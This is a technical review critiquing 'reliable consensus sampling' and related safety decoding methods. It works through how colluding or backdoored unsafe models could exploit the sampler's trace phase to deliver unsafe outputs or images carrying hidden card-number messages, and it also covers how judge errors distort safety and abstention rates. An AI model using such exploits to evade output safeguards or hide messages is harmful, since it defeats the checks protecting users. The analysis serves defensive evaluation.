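Step 2 follows the logic of consensus sampling. A candidate with a high acceptance probability had broad support and was rejected only by chance, so it is reasonable to bring it back.

Step 3 undermines that logic. Consensus sampling relies on the s smallest probabilities, and the k − s unsafe models can't raise all of those. But they can supply all of the k − s largest. If they all put their full weight on one output, it gets the highest possible sum, whatever probability the safe models give it. Step 2 is then the only protection, but when s is at least as large as R, it keeps the whole buffer and so gives no protection.

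The simplest example of the problem is R = 1. The sampler draws one candidate and returns it even if it fails the acceptance test, because the buffer holds nothing else. This is the same as picking a model at random and returning its output.

### The experiments and their missing column

Cui and colleagues compared the two samplers in simulations. They built the safe models' distributions from the outputs of three open Qwen models, two general-purpose and one specialised in detecting unsafe content, using harmful requests from HarmBench and AdvBench as prompts. They simulated the unsafe models by perturbing the safe distributions. They set s to just over half the number of models and report results from 8,000 repetitions. They counted an output as safe if a safe model produced it, regardless of its content.

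The experiments cover three settings. In the first, a minority of the models are unsafe. In the second, half are unsafe, which leaves the safe models one short of s, so the sampler's assumption that at least s models are safe is false. In the third, the unsafe models collude.

The main results table gives a safe rate and an abstention rate for each sampler, but no unsafe-delivery rate. If the safe rate is a share of all runs, readers can subtract both rates from 100% to get the unsafe-delivery rate, and divide the safe rate by the share of runs that delivered an output to get the conditional safe rate.

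| Setting | Sampler | Abstention rate | Safe-delivery rate | Unsafe-delivery rate | Conditional safe rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe minority | Consensus sampling | 71.79% | 20.39% | 7.82% | 72.3% |
| Unsafe minority | Reliable consensus sampling | 0% | 82.88% | 17.12% | 82.9% |
| Half unsafe | Consensus sampling | 72.52% | 15.83% | 11.65% | 57.6% |
| Half unsafe | Reliable consensus sampling | 0% | 81.49% | 18.51% | 81.5% |
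| Collusion | Consensus sampling | 82.95% | 1.45% | 15.60% | 8.5% |
| Collusion | Reliable consensus sampling | 0% | 67.90% | 32.10% | 67.9% |

In every setting, the new sampler, reliable consensus sampling, has a higher safe-delivery rate and a higher conditional safe rate, but also a higher unsafe-delivery rate. An output it delivers is more likely to be safe, yet a request is also more likely to return something unsafe because the sampler delivers more often. With an unsafe minority, it delivers about three and a half times as many outputs, and the increase in the share that are safe is too small to offset the larger number.

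The claim of a fivefold increase in safety comes from averages over the three settings. The safe-delivery rate rises from 12.56% to 77.42%, an increase of slightly more than five times the original value, and the unsafe-delivery rate rises from 11.69% to 22.58%. The safe-delivery rate rises mostly because the sampler answers where consensus sampling abstains.

#### The other reading of "safe rate"

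These calculations depend on whether the denominator of the safe rate includes abstentions (⊥). Cui and colleagues define the safe rate as the "proportion of final responses produced by the safe models", but don't specify whether ⊥ is a final response. They do say that frequent abstention lowers the safe rate of consensus sampling, which implies that ⊥ is counted. If it isn't, the published safe rates are already conditional safe rates, and the unsafe-delivery rates of consensus sampling differ from those calculated above.

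| Setting | Consensus sampling, abstentions in the denominator | Consensus sampling, abstentions left out | Reliable consensus sampling, either way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe minority | 7.82% | 22.46% | 17.12% |
| Half unsafe | 11.65% | 23.13% | 18.51% |
| Collusion | 15.60% | 16.80% | 32.10% |

On this alternative reading, the new sampler reduces unsafe deliveries in two of the three settings and nearly doubles them under collusion. But consensus sampling would take only a fifth of its deliveries from safe models even when most models are safe, which is much worse than picking a model at random. That makes this reading less plausible but doesn't rule it out. The abstract of the July 2026 conference version of *Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* repeats the claims and links to the code. A rerun that counted safe, unsafe and empty results separately would settle the question.

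The rest of this section uses the first reading, with abstentions in the denominator.

#### What fills the empty runs

Both samplers run the same rounds before the trace phase, so the difference between their results comes from that phase. When a minority of the models are unsafe, consensus sampling abstains in about 718 of 1,000 runs. In those runs, reliable consensus sampling returns about 625 safe outputs and 93 unsafe ones, so 87% of the added outputs are safe. That share is about 91% when half of the models are unsafe and 80% under collusion.

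These percentages are surprisingly high, given that outputs that passed the test in the ordinary way were safe only 72%, 58% and 8.5% of the time. In this simulation, a rejected candidate that the trace phase selects is more likely to be safe than an accepted one, and the gap is very large under collusion. The trace phase's picks are also safe much more often than random picks, which would be safe about half the time in the half-unsafe setting.

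The labels may be part of the explanation. If an unsafe model produces an output to which the safe models also assign high probability, consensus sampling readily accepts it, and the experiment counts it as unsafe even if it is harmless. The perturbation also matters, because unsafe models made by altering safe ones may rarely concentrate their probability on a single output, the behaviour that would exploit step 3.

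This pattern could also explain why, for a fixed number of models, the safe rate often peaks at an intermediate number of rounds, a result that Cui and colleagues leave open. In one of their collusion tests, the peak is at R = 9. The trace phase has few candidates to choose from when there are very few rounds, while very many rounds let more runs end in ordinary acceptance, which is less safe in this simulation. Measuring safe rates separately for accepted and traced outputs would test this explanation.

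#### Would more rounds do as well?

Raising R also reduces abstention and, for a fixed prompt, leaves the conditional safe rate of consensus sampling unchanged, so we can use the table to estimate how consensus sampling would do if it ran until it accepted something. Its unsafe-delivery rate would rise to about 28% with an unsafe minority, 42% with half the models unsafe and 92% under collusion, compared with 17%, 19% and 32% for reliable consensus sampling. The estimate is crude because the table pools different prompts and group sizes, but the differences are large. By this experiment's labels, using the trace phase leads to fewer unsafe outputs than raising R until consensus sampling accepts something.

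The new method is also faster. If every round had the same chance of success, consensus sampling would need about 14 times as many rounds to cut its abstention rate from 72% to 1%, and about 25 times as many to reach 1% under collusion. The two samplers' reported latencies are close, averaging 23.59 for consensus sampling and 21.63 for the new method. The algorithm is unlikely to explain this small advantage, since it runs the same rounds as consensus sampling and then does extra work.

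### A bound with a large "negligible" term

Cui and colleagues say that they prove an upper limit on the risk of reliable consensus sampling. An unsafe output can reach the user by passing the test in one of the R rounds or by winning in the trace phase. R-robustness limits the risk from the rounds. The simplest limit on the rest is the chance of entering the trace phase at all, which gives

unsafe-delivery rate ≤ R × (mean risk of the s safest models) + (1 − Z)^R

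where Z is the chance that a single round returns something. The guarantee is useful only if the last term is negligible, as Cui and colleagues take it to be. In cryptography, a negligible quantity shrinks faster than any power of 1/λ as λ, the *security parameter*, grows. Cui and colleagues set R = λ + 1. If Z stays at 1/2 and λ is 128, the term is 2⁻¹²⁹, which nobody needs to worry about.

The term (1 − Z)^R in the guarantee is also the abstention rate of consensus sampling, because the trace phase begins only when consensus sampling abstains. With Z = 1/2 and λ = 128, consensus sampling would almost never abstain, so the trace phase would rarely run. The guarantee is therefore strong only when the new method makes almost no difference. In the experiments, the "negligible" term is consensus sampling's abstention rate of 72% to 83%. A limit that high is compatible with almost any result,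 including the unsafe-delivery rates of 17% to 32%.

A larger λ doesn't necessarily help, because the experimental design makes the number of models grow in proportion to R. Suppose there are 4R + 1 models and a bare majority of them, 2R + 1, are safe and identical. If the others give no probability to anything the safe models produce, only one of the s smallest probabilities for a safe output is above zero, and Z is 1/(2R + 1). The chance of entering the trace phase is then

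(1 − 1/(2R + 1))^R ≈ e^(−1/2) ≈ 61%

however large R becomes. More rounds give the sampler more chances, but the additional hostile models make each chance smaller. This is an extreme case, since the simulated unsafe models are perturbed copies that presumably overlap with the safe ones to some extent. It shows that the term can stay large as λ grows unless something keeps Z from shrinking.

### The worst case

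By the optimality theorem of Kalai and colleagues, q*, the distribution of the outputs that consensus sampling delivers, has a lower worst-case factor than any other sampler that always answers. Reliable consensus sampling follows q* when a run ends with an ordinary acceptance, but may follow a different distribution in the trace phase. Its worst-case factor is therefore higher unless the trace phase reproduces q* exactly. When it is higher, the user would be better off with q* for some group of safe models and some unsafe output.

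The difference can be large, as in the three-output example, where two models produce the unsafe output u 1% of the time and the third always produces it. At R = 3, all three rounds fail in 21.1% of runs. Step 2 removes u if it appears only once among the three rejected candidates, because its acceptance probability is about 3%, against 60% for each safe output. If u appears two or three times, at least one copy survives. Step 4 then selects it, because the third model gives it a probability of 1, while the highest probabilities of the two safe outputs are 0.60 and 0.59.

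This happens in 12.3% of all runs. Adding the 1.95% in which u passes the ordinary test gives an unsafe-delivery rate of 14.2%.

| R | Consensus sampling, abstention rate | Consensus sampling, unsafe-delivery rate | Reliable consensus sampling, unsafe-delivery rate | Unsafe share of trace-phase outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 59.5% | 1.00% | 34.0% | 55.5% |
| 2 | 35.4% | 1.60% | 30.0% | 80.2% |
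| 3 | 21.1% | 1.95% | 14.2% | 58.2% |
| 5 | 7.5% | 2.29% | 4.2% | 26.3% |
| 10 | 0.6% | 2.46% | 2.47% | 2.5% |

At R = 3, replacing abstention with the trace phase adds 8.8 percentage points of safe outputs and 12.3 points of unsafe ones. Raising R to 10 instead lowers abstention to 0.6%, with an unsafe-delivery rate of 2.46%. If no abstention is acceptable, consensus sampling could run until it accepts a candidate, which takes 2.5 rounds on average here and returns u 2.47% of the time. That procedure has a worst-case factor of 2.47, compared with 14.2 for reliable consensus sampling at R = 3.

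The last row is more favourable to the new method. At R = 10, step 2 keeps only the best two of ten rejected candidates, so u is kept only if it fills at least nine of the ten places. The trace phase then does little harm, but it also contributes little.

#### Hidden messages and backdoors

The same calculation can be done for the image test by Kalai and colleagues, in which consensus sampling never returned an image with a hidden card number. Reliable consensus sampling would return such an image in about 9% of runs at R = 3 and about 4% at R = 4. The doctored image has a probability of 1 under its own source, while any ordinary image has a tiny probability under every source, so step 4 selects the doctored image whenever it reaches that step.

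Never abstaining removes consensus sampling's limit of a few bits on how much information hostile models can leak. In the trace phase, the user can receive an output that only a hostile model would have produced, and that output can carry a complete message.

Kalai and colleagues expect their method to be more useful against backdoors (hidden behaviour that a secret trigger activates) than against jailbreaks, because some jailbreaks work on many models at once. To get past consensus sampling, an attacker would have to plant a backdoor with the same trigger in more than k − s of the models. With the trace phase, one compromised model can be enough, as with the third model in the example.

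#### How far the example reaches

An example with three models and three outputs supports only limited conclusions. The numbers are invented, they describe a single prompt, and the hostile model behaves in a way that suits step 3. The simulations by Cui and colleagues cover many prompts and group sizes, and in them the trace phase mostly selected outputs from safe models. The example doesn't show how often a real group of models would resemble one case or the other.

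It does bear on the claim that the method tolerates "extreme adversarial behaviors". Cui and colleagues let the adversary control the unsafe models completely, so it could make one behave like the third model. This takes no skill or knowledge of the safe models, since the hostile model only has to give the same output every time.

A larger group makes the attack more effective if step 2 keeps the whole buffer. Suppose there are 37 models and R = 9, which corresponds to λ = 8. Nineteen of the models are safe and identical, and the other 18 always return the same unsafe output, which the safe models never produce. Consensus sampling abstains on 61% of runs and never returns the unsafe output. Reliable consensus sampling keeps all nine rejected candidates in those runs, because s is 19. The unsafe output is almost certain to be among them and is always selected if it is, so the sampler returns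 it in 61% of runs. A random choice among the 37 models would return it in 49%.

In the simulated collusion, the new sampler's unsafe-delivery rate was 32%. The simulated colluders therefore can't have been the strongest the stated threat model allows, at least for groups like this one. A test with colluders that all back a single output would be easy to add and more informative than repeating the existing experiments.

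### Coins, feedback and scores

An appendix to the paper describes a compromise in which the sampler flips a coin after R failed rounds, then either abstains or enters the trace phase. Cui and colleagues say that this gains efficiency but loses some safety, which is correct if safety is measured by their safe rate. For the unsafe-minority setting, a fair coin should give an abstention rate of about 36%, a safe-delivery rate of 52% and an unsafe-delivery rate of 12.5%, each halfway between the two samplers' results. But that unsafe-delivery rate is lower than the 17% of the version that always answers. Whether the coin flip makes the sampler more or less safe therefore depends on whether abstentions count against the sampler.

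The paper's other safeguard works after delivery. The sampler records which models gave a delivered output a high probability, and if someone later finds the output unsafe, a feedback algorithm adds the responsible model to a list of suspects. This is a sensible answer to the attack on step 3, because a hostile model that puts all its probability on one output will appear in that output's record. The safeguard requires that models can't deny or alter the probabilities they reported. Cui and colleagues suggest enforcing this with cryptographic tools such as a blockchain.

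In the simulations, about 90% of the models that the algorithm flagged were unsafe. That figure doesn't measure how many unsafe models it missed. The other 10% were safe, and losing safe models is a problem for a group in which they are only a bare majority. Feedback also depends on someone eventually noticing the harm. People may discover a planted security hole after an attack, but they may never notice a card number hidden in an image. Until someone notices, the feedback algorithm has nothing to act on, and each request carries the full risk of the trace phase.

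Cui and colleagues also propose a version for commercial models that don't reveal their probabilities, in which each model scores how strongly it supports each candidate. They report no tests of this version. The bounds in this and the previous section would not hold for it without further conditions, because they rely on each model's probabilities summing to one. A hostile model that assigns a high probability to one output has less left for all the others, but it could give every unsafe candidate the highest score.

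## What counts as safe, and what counts as abstaining?

The published safe rates for reliable consensus sampling use an unusual definition, under which an output is safe if a safe model produced it, whatever it contains. The image test of consensus sampling instead used a program that searches each image for a hidden card number. Most other studies have a person or a language model read the output and decide. These methods can give very different safe rates for the same outputs. Abstention raises a similar problem, because a run can fail to answer in several ways and researchers classify them differently.

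### Labelling by source

In *Towards Provably Secure Generative AI*, Cui and colleagues argue that harm in a text is partly subjective, so nobody can define it precisely enough for a proof. Jailbreak studies often check a reply for words such as "Sorry" or "Sure", but they dismiss these words as temporary experimental observations. Other studies use a *judge model*, a language model that reads a reply and rates its safety. Cui and colleagues object that nobody can interpret how a judge model reaches its rating or prove the rating correct. The source label avoids these problems because the experimenter in a simulation decides which models are unsafe, so every output has an exact label without anyone reading it.

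But the label can be exact and still have little to do with safety. Suppose three models are identical and the experimenter calls one of them unsafe. Picking a model at random then gives an unsafe rate of one third, although all three have the same output distribution. Consensus sampling gives the same rate because all three models assign the same probability to any candidate. The sampler therefore accepts the first candidate it draws, which comes from the "unsafe" model a third of the time.

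The measured rate can even improve as the unsafe model gets worse. Suppose the two safe models are identical and never produce a certain harmful output. Model 3 behaves exactly like them on some runs and returns the harmful output on the rest. For s = 2 and R = 1, the formulas for consensus sampling give these rates:

| How often model 3 returns the harmful output | Abstention rate | Deliveries with harmful content | Deliveries that came from model 3 |
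|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 0% | 0% | 33.3% |
| 10% of runs | 5% | 0% | 31.0% |
| 50% of runs | 25% | 0% | 20.0% |
| Always | 50% | 0% | 0% |

Under the source label, the last column is the conditional unsafe rate. It is highest in the first row, where model 3 does no harm.

R-robustness doesn't limit this rate either. It limits the probability of any fixed set of outputs, and the outputs produced by model 3 aren't a fixed set if the other models can produce the same text. If the bound did apply, the rate in the first row would have to be zero, since safe models never produce an unsafe output under this label.

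The source label works better when the unsafe model behaves very differently from the safe ones. In the earlier example with outputs a, b and u, 2.42% of deliveries come from the hostile model and 2.47% have unsafe content. Cui and colleagues simulate unsafe models by perturbing copies of safe ones, so their models probably fall between that example and the identical models. The source label can also be wrong in the other direction, because it counts insecure code from a safe model as safe.

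### Testing for planted content

Kalai and colleagues could test for harmful content directly because they had planted it. Their unsafe set contains the images from which a decoding program with the secret key recovers the card number. In the idealised version of the hiding scheme, averaging over all possible keys leaves the distribution of images exactly unchanged, so without the key even an ideal judge could not tell from an image alone whether it was doctored.

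The decoder made no errors on the 150 doctored images, which is consistent with a miss rate of up to about 2%. Its main limitation is that it tests for only one harm. An image with a message hidden under a different key would pass, as would a violent image.

A content test also counts accidental matches, which the source label ignores. In the test on 64-bit strings with a one-bit message, about two thirds of the outputs consensus sampling delivers contain the message, but only about one third come from the unsafe source. The content test better measures what users receive, while the source label better measures how often the adversary's model supplied it.

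### Having someone read the output

When nobody planted the harm and nobody knows which models are unsafe, a person or a judge model has to read the output and label it. This is the only one of the three kinds of label that works for ordinary harms in deployed systems. Cui and colleagues' objection is correct for proofs, but it is less serious for measurement, because researchers can estimate a judge's error rate by comparing its verdicts with careful human labels.

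Two error rates matter. *Sensitivity* is the share of unsafe outputs that the judge flags, and the *false-alarm rate* is the share of safe outputs that it flags. If v is the true unsafe share of delivered outputs, then

flagged share = sensitivity × v + false-alarm rate × (1 − v)

Suppose a judge has a sensitivity of 90% and a false-alarm rate of 5%. A sampler with a true unsafe rate of 2% then has a measured rate of 1.8% + 4.9% = 6.7%, and a sampler with a true rate of 1% has a measured rate of 0.9% + 4.95% = 5.85%. The first sampler is twice as risky as the second, but its measured rate is only about 15% higher. Almost three quarters of its flagged outputs are false alarms. Telling the two samplers apart takes over five times as many outputs as it would with perfect labels.

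Solving the equation for v gives a correction, which epidemiologists also use for imperfect diagnostic tests:

v = (flagged share − false-alarm rate) / (sensitivity − false-alarm rate)

For the first sampler, this is (6.7 − 5) / (90 − 5) = 2%, as it should be.

The formula applies to delivered outputs, because a judge can't assess an empty result. Sampler A from the first section delivered 320 outputs in 1,000 runs. The judge would flag 33 of them, 18 correctly and 15 by mistake. Dividing the 33 flags by all 1,000 runs and then applying the formula gives −2%, which is impossible. Dividing by the 320 deliveries gives 10.3%, which the formula corrects to 6.25%, the true unsafe rate among delivered outputs. Multiplying that by A's coverage of 32% gives its true unsafe-delivery rate of 2%.

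### How accurate are safety judges?

Two recent papers report enough to calculate both error rates. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) compared an automated evaluator with human labels on jailbreak attempts. The labellers counted a jailbreak as successful only if the reply complied, served the attacker's goal and, for technical requests, was specific enough for an expert to assess. *SARSteer* (2025) presents a method for making audio-input models refuse harmful requests. Its annotators labelled 500 replies without knowing which model or defence produced them or what the judge had decided.

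| Study | Sensitivity | False-alarm rate | How a true unsafe rate of 2% would appear |
|---|---|---|---|
| *AI Security Leaderboard* | 76.4% | 2.3% | 3.8% |
| *SARSteer* | 98.4% | 13.7% | 15.4% |

The second row comes from the published counts. The judge flagged 183 of the 186 replies that humans called unsafe and 43 of the 314 that they called safe. *SARSteer* reports the judge's false-negative rate as 3 out of 500, but the correction requires the rate among unsafe replies, which is 3 out of 186.

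Some papers publish only totals. In *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety* (2026), human labellers called 136 of 300 replies unsafe and GPT-4o called 150 unsafe. The paper describes these totals as closely consistent, but the two sets of labels could differ on anywhere from 14 to 286 replies, so the totals can't be used to correct a rate.

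### When the correction fails

A judge's errors can depend on the kind of output. All 43 false alarms in *SARSteer* began with a clear refusal and went on to harmless related content, such as why the request is dangerous or how to prevent the harm. If one sampler refuses in this way more often than another, it will therefore have more false alarms, and applying the same correction to both would make that sampler look less safe than it is.

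Error rates also vary by subject. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, the false-alarm rate was 7.6% for chemical threats and below 3% for every other type of harm. The evaluator missed 33% of successful jailbreaks in biology and 11.4% in cybersecurity. If a model never gave a harmful answer about chemical threats, the evaluator would still flag 7.6% of its replies, and correcting with the overall error rates would give an estimated jailbreak rate of about 7%.

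When few outputs are unsafe, a small error in the false-alarm rate can greatly change the corrected rate. In the example with a flagged share of 6.7%, the corrected rate is 3.1% if the false-alarm rate is 4%, 2% if it is 5%, and 0.8% if it is 6%. Estimating a 5% false-alarm rate to within one percentage point takes about 1,800 human-labeled safe outputs. With smaller validation samples, the uncertainty in the false-alarm rate can exceed the difference between the samplers.

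The formula has no solution when sensitivity equals the false-alarm rate, since the judge's verdicts are then unrelated to safety. This happens with hidden messages, where no judge can do better than chance. A similar failure occurs when the same judge filters a sampler's outputs and then evaluates them. The remaining unsafe outputs are the ones the judge missed, so it will probably miss them again.

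### Replies between an answer and an abstention

Consensus sampling makes abstentions easy to count, because the algorithm either returns ⊥ or doesn't. Replies in words are harder to classify. In *RISA*, Chang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) measured refusals and unsafe compliance separately. The model Qwen2.5-3B refused 63% of 200 harmful prompts from the Do-Not-Answer set, yet two judge models found almost no unsafe compliance. Counting every non-refusal as unsafe would have given an unsafe rate of 37% instead of roughly zero.

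RISA, a method for correcting a model's refusals, raised the refusal rate on these prompts to 86%. The unsafe rate stayed at about zero, so the additional refusals prevented no harm that the judges could detect. On harmless prompts that only sound risky, the unmodified model refused 26% and gave safe, responsive answers to 49%. The remaining quarter of its responses were neither, and would be hard to classify in a scheme with only safe, unsafe and empty results.

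Written refusals can also distort the rates of consensus sampling, because models are much more likely to produce the same short stock phrase than the same long answer. Suppose three models each return "I can't help with that" on 20% of samples and otherwise write long answers with almost no overlap. With s = 2 and R = 10, the sampler abstains on about 11% of runs and returns the refusal on the other 89%. If refusals count as safe outputs, the safe-delivery rate is 89%, although the sampler never answers the question.

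Some replies are unusable without being refusals. A judge can give them a third label, "invalid". 

In *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety*, GPT-4o labeled none of one model's English replies as invalid, but it gave that label to 94 of the model's 311 Swahili replies. It labeled 129 of the Swahili replies as unsafe, which is 41% of all the Swahili replies but 59% of the valid ones. Excluding invalid replies therefore raises the unsafe rate by 18 percentage points.

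### Unreadable replies in tool calls

*Repair, Not Improvement* (Lee, 2026) examines a case where format alone changes the abstention rate. A language model receives a request and a list of ten software tools, and must name the right tool or reply "None" if none fits. Developers often restrict such a model with a *grammar*, a rule that permits only certain tokens, so it can output only a valid tool name or "None".

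The experiment used 200 requests with a suitable tool and the same 200 with that tool missing from the list. Three small Qwen3 models handled them in English and Korean under three conditions. The first allowed replies of up to 256 tokens, the second ended each reply after its first line, and the third kept the one-line limit and added the grammar. A reply counted as a correct abstention if it contained "None" and named no tool before that word.

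For the smallest model in Korean, the one-line limit lowered correct abstentions by 20.0 percentage points, and the grammar then raised them by 19.5. Comparing only the first and third conditions would show a change of −0.5 points and hide both effects. In English, the limit lowered the same model's correct abstentions by 6.0 points, and the grammar lowered them by another 23.5.

Across the experiment, the grammar turned 698 failures on requests without a suitable tool into correct abstentions. In 545 of these cases, the earlier reply contained no readable answer. Lee concludes that the grammar repaired the output and did not improve the model's judgment. The result also depends on counting unreadable replies as failures. If the surrounding software calls no tool when it can't read a reply, a researcher could reasonably count that reply as a correct abstention, because the effect is the same.

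### Abstention under a stated scoring rule

In *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, Moon (2026) tested a scoring rule that Adam Kalai and colleagues had proposed in work on why language models make things up. The prompt states a threshold t. A correct answer earns 1, a wrong answer 0 and an abstention t, so a model should answer only if its chance of being right exceeds t.

Moon gave 500 short factual questions to 12 versions of open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. The wording of the prompt had a very large effect on the average abstention rate:

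| Instruction | Abstention rate |
|---|---|
| No rule | 4% |
| No rule, plus "Reply with only your answer, or with 'I abstain'" | 54% |
| Scoring rule with t = 0.75 | 20% |
| The same rule, plus the "I abstain" line | 91% |
| The same rule, plus a request for a short reply | 9% |
| Permission to say "I don't know", with no threshold | 55% |

The threshold had little effect. Raising t from 0.5 to 0.9 should make a model abstain more, but the abstention rate fell by 0.8 points with the "I abstain" line and by 5.5 points without it. Rates with the line were already too high to rise much, but that can't explain the fall without it.

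The 20% in the table also depends on the method used to identify abstentions. A judge model assessed the content of each reply, while a simpler rule looked for phrases such as "I don't know" or "not sure" in the first sentence. Of all the replies to the scoring rule, 12.7% declared an abstention in the first sentence, and only the judge classified another 7.7% as abstentions. For one reasoning model, the judge counted 20% of replies as abstentions and the phrase rule counted 1%.

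The judge seems more reliable here. It agreed with human-checked labels on 97.1% of 240 random replies, compared with 83.8% for the program that used the phrase rule, though those figures cover the grading of answers as well as abstentions. Reasoning models can reach the length limit before they finish thinking, so researchers must also choose how to score unfinished replies. Moon coded them as abstentions, whereas Lee scored unreadable ones as failures.

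### Abstention caused by an extra option

Adding one answer option can have a similar effect. In *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty*, Ling, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave three commercial models 1,000 logic problems whose correct answers were all "true" or "false". When the prompt also offered "Unknown", the models chose it 34.5% of the time on average, and accuracy fell by 19.8 percentage points. Abstention ranged from 15.4% for one model on the easier problems to 69.4% for another on the harder ones. On ordinary four-option questions, the models chose the extra option in at most 7.4% of replies.

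Replacing "Unknown" with "Triangular" or "Cerulean" had little effect, changing the abstention rate by at most 6.2 points. One model's output described "Cerulean" as a placeholder for uncertainty. A program that searched for phrases such as "I don't know" would miss these abstentions.

Ling and colleagues then removed the extra option and repeated the problems on which the models had abstained. The models got about 66% right, which the researchers take as evidence that the models could have answered. But with two options, a model that knows a third of the answers and guesses the rest would score about the same. The prompt clearly caused many of the abstentions, but the models may still have been unsure of the answer in a large share of them.

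### What to check before comparing two papers

Safe and abstention rates can depend heavily on how outputs are classified. Suppose 1,000 runs produce 500 safe answers, 40 unsafe answers, 200 plain refusals, 60 refusals followed by harmless discussion, 100 unreadable replies and 100 empty results.

| Coding | Abstention rate | Safe-delivery rate | Unsafe-delivery rate | Conditional safe rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
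| Only empty results are abstentions, and everything harmless is safe | 10% | 86% | 4% | 95.6% |
| Refusals and unreadable replies are also abstentions | 46% | 50% | 4% | 92.6% |
| As in the first row, but the judge flags refusals with discussion as unsafe | 10% | 80% | 10% | 88.9% |

Before comparing such rates across papers, a reader needs to know:

- whether the safety label describes an output's content or its source, and which harms it covers
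- the judge's sensitivity and false-alarm rate on outputs from the samplers in question
- how the paper counts refusals, mixed replies, and unreadable or unfinished ones
- the exact prompt, including any abstention option or examples that use it, and the length limit

A paper that publishes a separate count for each kind of result lets readers apply either paper's coding to both.

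## How do other decoding methods trade safety against withheld or altered outputs?

Consensus sampling needs several models and lowers risk by sometimes abstaining. Many other methods use a single model and never abstain. These *steering* methods change how the model picks its next token, so that a response that is becoming harmful continues differently. A safe rate doesn't describe them completely, because steering also changes responses that would have been safe anyway. Another group of methods draws complete answers and withholds those that fail a test, with a statistical limit on the errors that get through.

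### Filtering tokens by predicted safety

*Selective Safety Steering via Value-Filtered Decoding* (Einbinder, Davidov and colleagues, 2026) presents a steering method designed to leave safe responses unchanged. The method uses a *value function*, which gives the probability that the finished response will be safe if the model continues as usual from the prompt and the text written so far. The value can change with every token, and at the end of the response it is 1 if the response is safe and 0 if not.

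The user chooses a threshold c, and the program repeats these steps for every token:

1. Draw a candidate token from the model.
2. Estimate the value of the response with this token added.
3. Keep the token if the value is at least c. Otherwise draw up to 39 more candidates and keep the first one that passes.
4. If all 40 fail, keep the candidate with the highest value.

Step 4 is why the method never abstains. Apart from that step, the method removes the low-value tokens from the model's distribution and rescales the remaining probabilities to sum to one. Of all distributions that exclude those tokens, the result is the closest to the original by KL divergence, a standard measure of how much two distributions differ.

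Einbinder and colleagues prove that filtering with exact values never lowers the expected safety of a response. The same definitions also imply that, with exact values, any threshold c above zero would block every unsafe response except in runs that reach step 4. This is because the last token must also pass the filter, and by then the value is either 0 or 1. Raising c further would only change more safe responses. In practice, a higher threshold does improve safety because the program estimates the values with some error.

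### A limit on unnecessary changes

The filter intervenes unnecessarily when it rejects a token in a response that would have ended safely. Einbinder and colleagues prove a limit on how often this happens. They write it with an average over prompts, which simplifies to

share of safe responses changed ≤ c / (1 − c) × (unsafe share / safe share)

where the last two shares describe the unmodified model.

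Suppose the model gives 840 safe and 160 unsafe responses in 1,000 runs, and c is 0.2. Once a run's value falls below 0.2, it has less than a one-in-five chance of ending safely, so on average such runs include at most one safe response for every four unsafe ones. Only 160 responses are unsafe, so these runs include at most 40 safe ones. The filter therefore changes at most 40 of the 840 safe responses, or 4.8%.

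At c = 0.5, the limit rises to 19%. For a model that is unsafe half the time, the limit at c = 0.5 is 100%, which is uninformative.

### Calibrating the threshold

The exact values are unknown, so Einbinder and colleagues trained a small neural network to estimate them from the model's internal activations. The training data came from 5,000 prompts with 16 or 24 responses each, which a judge model labeled for safety. The network separates safe from unsafe responses well, but its probabilities are off by 13 to 20 percentage points on average. The limit above assumes exact values, so it may not hold for these estimates.

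*Conformal calibration* provides a guarantee that doesn't depend on the quality of the estimates. It uses held-out data, meaning examples that played no part in training:

1. Collect the unmodified model's responses to held-out prompts and keep only the safe ones.
2. For each response, record the lowest value that the network estimated at any point. The filter would change the response exactly when this minimum is below c.
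3. Sort the minimums and set c so that only a chosen share α of them lies below it.

With 860 safe responses and α = 5%, c is the 43rd-lowest of their minimum values. The minimum of a new safe response from the same source is equally likely to take any of the 861 possible ranks, so its chance of falling below c is at most 43/861, just under 5%. This bound depends only on the ranks, so it holds even if the network is poor. But a poor network gives some safe responses very low values, which lowers c and lets more unsafe text through.

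The conformal guarantee covers only runs in which the unmodified model would have been safe, and it does not limit unsafe deliveries. R-robustness does limit them, but it allows any amount of abstention. R-robustness also holds for every prompt, while the conformal guarantee is an average over prompts like the held-out ones, so an attacker who writes unusual prompts can make the filter behave quite differently.

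In the experiments, the rate of unnecessary changes stayed close to α on all three datasets.

### Other ways to use the same values

The main alternative is *Gibbs reweighting*, which multiplies each token's probability by e^(λV), where V is the token's value and λ sets the strength, then rescales. Controlled decoding approximates this by drawing a batch of candidates and choosing among them with these weights. CARDS is designed to produce a similar distribution by accepting or rejecting candidates against a target value that rises as the response gets longer. ARGS takes the most probable tokens, adds w times each token's value to its probability, and picks the token with the highest total.

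The following invented example applies three of these rules to one risky step and one harmless step.

| Step | Token | Model's probability | Value | Filter, c = 0.5 | Gibbs, λ = 2 | ARGS, w = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risky | A | 60% | 0.30 | 0% | 29.5% | 0% |
| Risky | B | 30% | 0.95 | 75% | 54.2% | 100% |
| Risky | C | 10% | 0.90 | 25% | 16.3% | 0% |
| Harmless | D | 60% | 0.92 | 60% | 57.1% | 100% |
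| Harmless | E | 30% | 0.99 | 30% | 32.8% | 0% |
| Harmless | F | 10% | 0.95 | 10% | 10.1% | 0% |

In the risky step, Gibbs reweighting still picks the dangerous token A almost 30% of the time. In the harmless step, only the filter leaves the model's probabilities unchanged. The Gibbs shift is small, but it recurs at every token, so a long response will almost certainly change somewhere. ARGS always picks the same token, which removes all randomness. In the experiments, the three competing methods changed every response.

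Einbinder and colleagues also argue that a threshold filter is less sensitive to estimation errors than Gibbs reweighting. An error affects the filter only if it moves a value across the threshold c, whereas Gibbs reweighting puts the error into an exponent. To test this, they added noise to the estimates, and the filter was safer than controlled decoding in 14 of 15 comparisons.

This evidence is weaker than it looks. The researchers chose settings that gave the two methods similar estimated thresholds, which meant running controlled decoding at the lowest strength they had tried. On the PKU-SafeRLHF dataset, the filter's safe rate was therefore 14 points higher before they added any noise. Noise as large as the natural spread of the estimates then reduced the filter's safe rate from 93.5% to 85.0%, while controlled decoding's rose from 79.5% to 82.5%. The filter stayed ahead, but it was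 more sensitive to noise on this dataset.

### Results on HH-RLHF and BeaverTails

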